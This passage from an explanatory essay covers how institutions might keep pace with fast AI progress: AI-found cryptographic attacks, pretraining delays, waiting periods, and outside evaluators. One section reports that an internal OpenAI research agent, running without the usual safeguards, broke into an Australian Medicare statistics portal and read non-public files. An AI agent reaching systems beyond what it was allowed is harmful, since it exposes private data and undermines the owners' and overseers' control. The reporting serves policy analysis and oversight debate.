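The replacements may have weaknesses too. In July 2026 an Anthropic model found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK wasn't yet in use, so the attack did no damage. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that AI became good at codebreaking at almost the best possible time, because cryptographers are still choosing the replacements. Otto (2026),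 in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that readiness now means being able to change algorithms easily, rather than trusting any one of them.

### Three months in Australia

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

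| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had a record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI may have recorded the breach before 12 August, in which case it waited even longer to tell anyone. It then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The agent had read some non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still thought the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

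The government had no warning for the first 83 of the 92 days, so faster officials could have saved at most nine. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly. One likely reason is that their researchers were looking for such weaknesses, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through records of billions of agent runs. Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

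### Rules that wait for a trigger

One way to respond faster is to agree in advance on a rule that takes effect when a measurement reaches a set level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines American legislation that would do something like this. It would let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Legislators would debate the rule beforehand, so nobody would need to start writing a law when a dangerous model appeared. The rule would also stay useful for longer than one based on computing power.

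A threshold on a test score could trigger far too early, given that Naam found a gap of more than a hundredfold between benchmarks and real research tasks. It could also trigger too late if a model has abilities that nobody thought to test. Testing must also be frequent, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, capabilities could grow tenfold between annual tests. And the tests have to cover models that companies use only internally, like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

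Officials would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects disputes over these decisions because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He still wants the government to have this power, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which is easier to check than safety.

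### Evaluators and tools for officials

Australia's experience suggests that governments need to learn about problems sooner. Amodei would require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Lifland supports this. Anthropic already has such evaluators. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have shortened the 83 days before the company's email, but only if the evaluator searched the right records and the rules allowed direct contact with the Australian government.

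Access doesn't let evaluators stop anything, and a company that invites them can set conditions, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei was proposing rules for a race that his own company was winning. A legal duty to admit evaluators, with a regulator to receive their reports, would answer part of that objection, but the law would take time to pass.

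AI could also help officials do their own work faster. In 2025 the British government tested a tool that sorts public responses to proposed policies, and estimated that it could save about 75,000 days of staff work a year. In the Australian case, software that read the inbox instantly would have saved a day and a half. But reading and drafting are only part of making a rule. If they take up two years of an eight-year process and AI makes them ten times as fast, the process still takes 6.2 years, because negotiations, votes and court cases take as long as before.

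### Slowing the technology

The remaining option is to give institutions more time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

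Anthropic has since taken a small step by itself, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

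The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, which keeps most of the feedback loop running. The estimate measures only the postponement, so it leaves out any benefit the company gets from using the six weeks to make its AI model harder to steal.

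Amodei's proposed waiting period would do more. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

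Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. The comparison isn't exact, because Fermi's rods reduced the loop strength, k, while a waiting period lengthens the generation time. The waiting period also doesn't add the full 60 days to every round of improvement, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Nobody in this debate thinks a few months alone would be enough. Amodei hopes slowing down could gain a year or two, but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres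 an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The usefulness of a short delay depends on what people have ready. Five months is far too short to write an American workplace standard at the average pace, but it would cover most of the switch to new encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by the middle of 2027.
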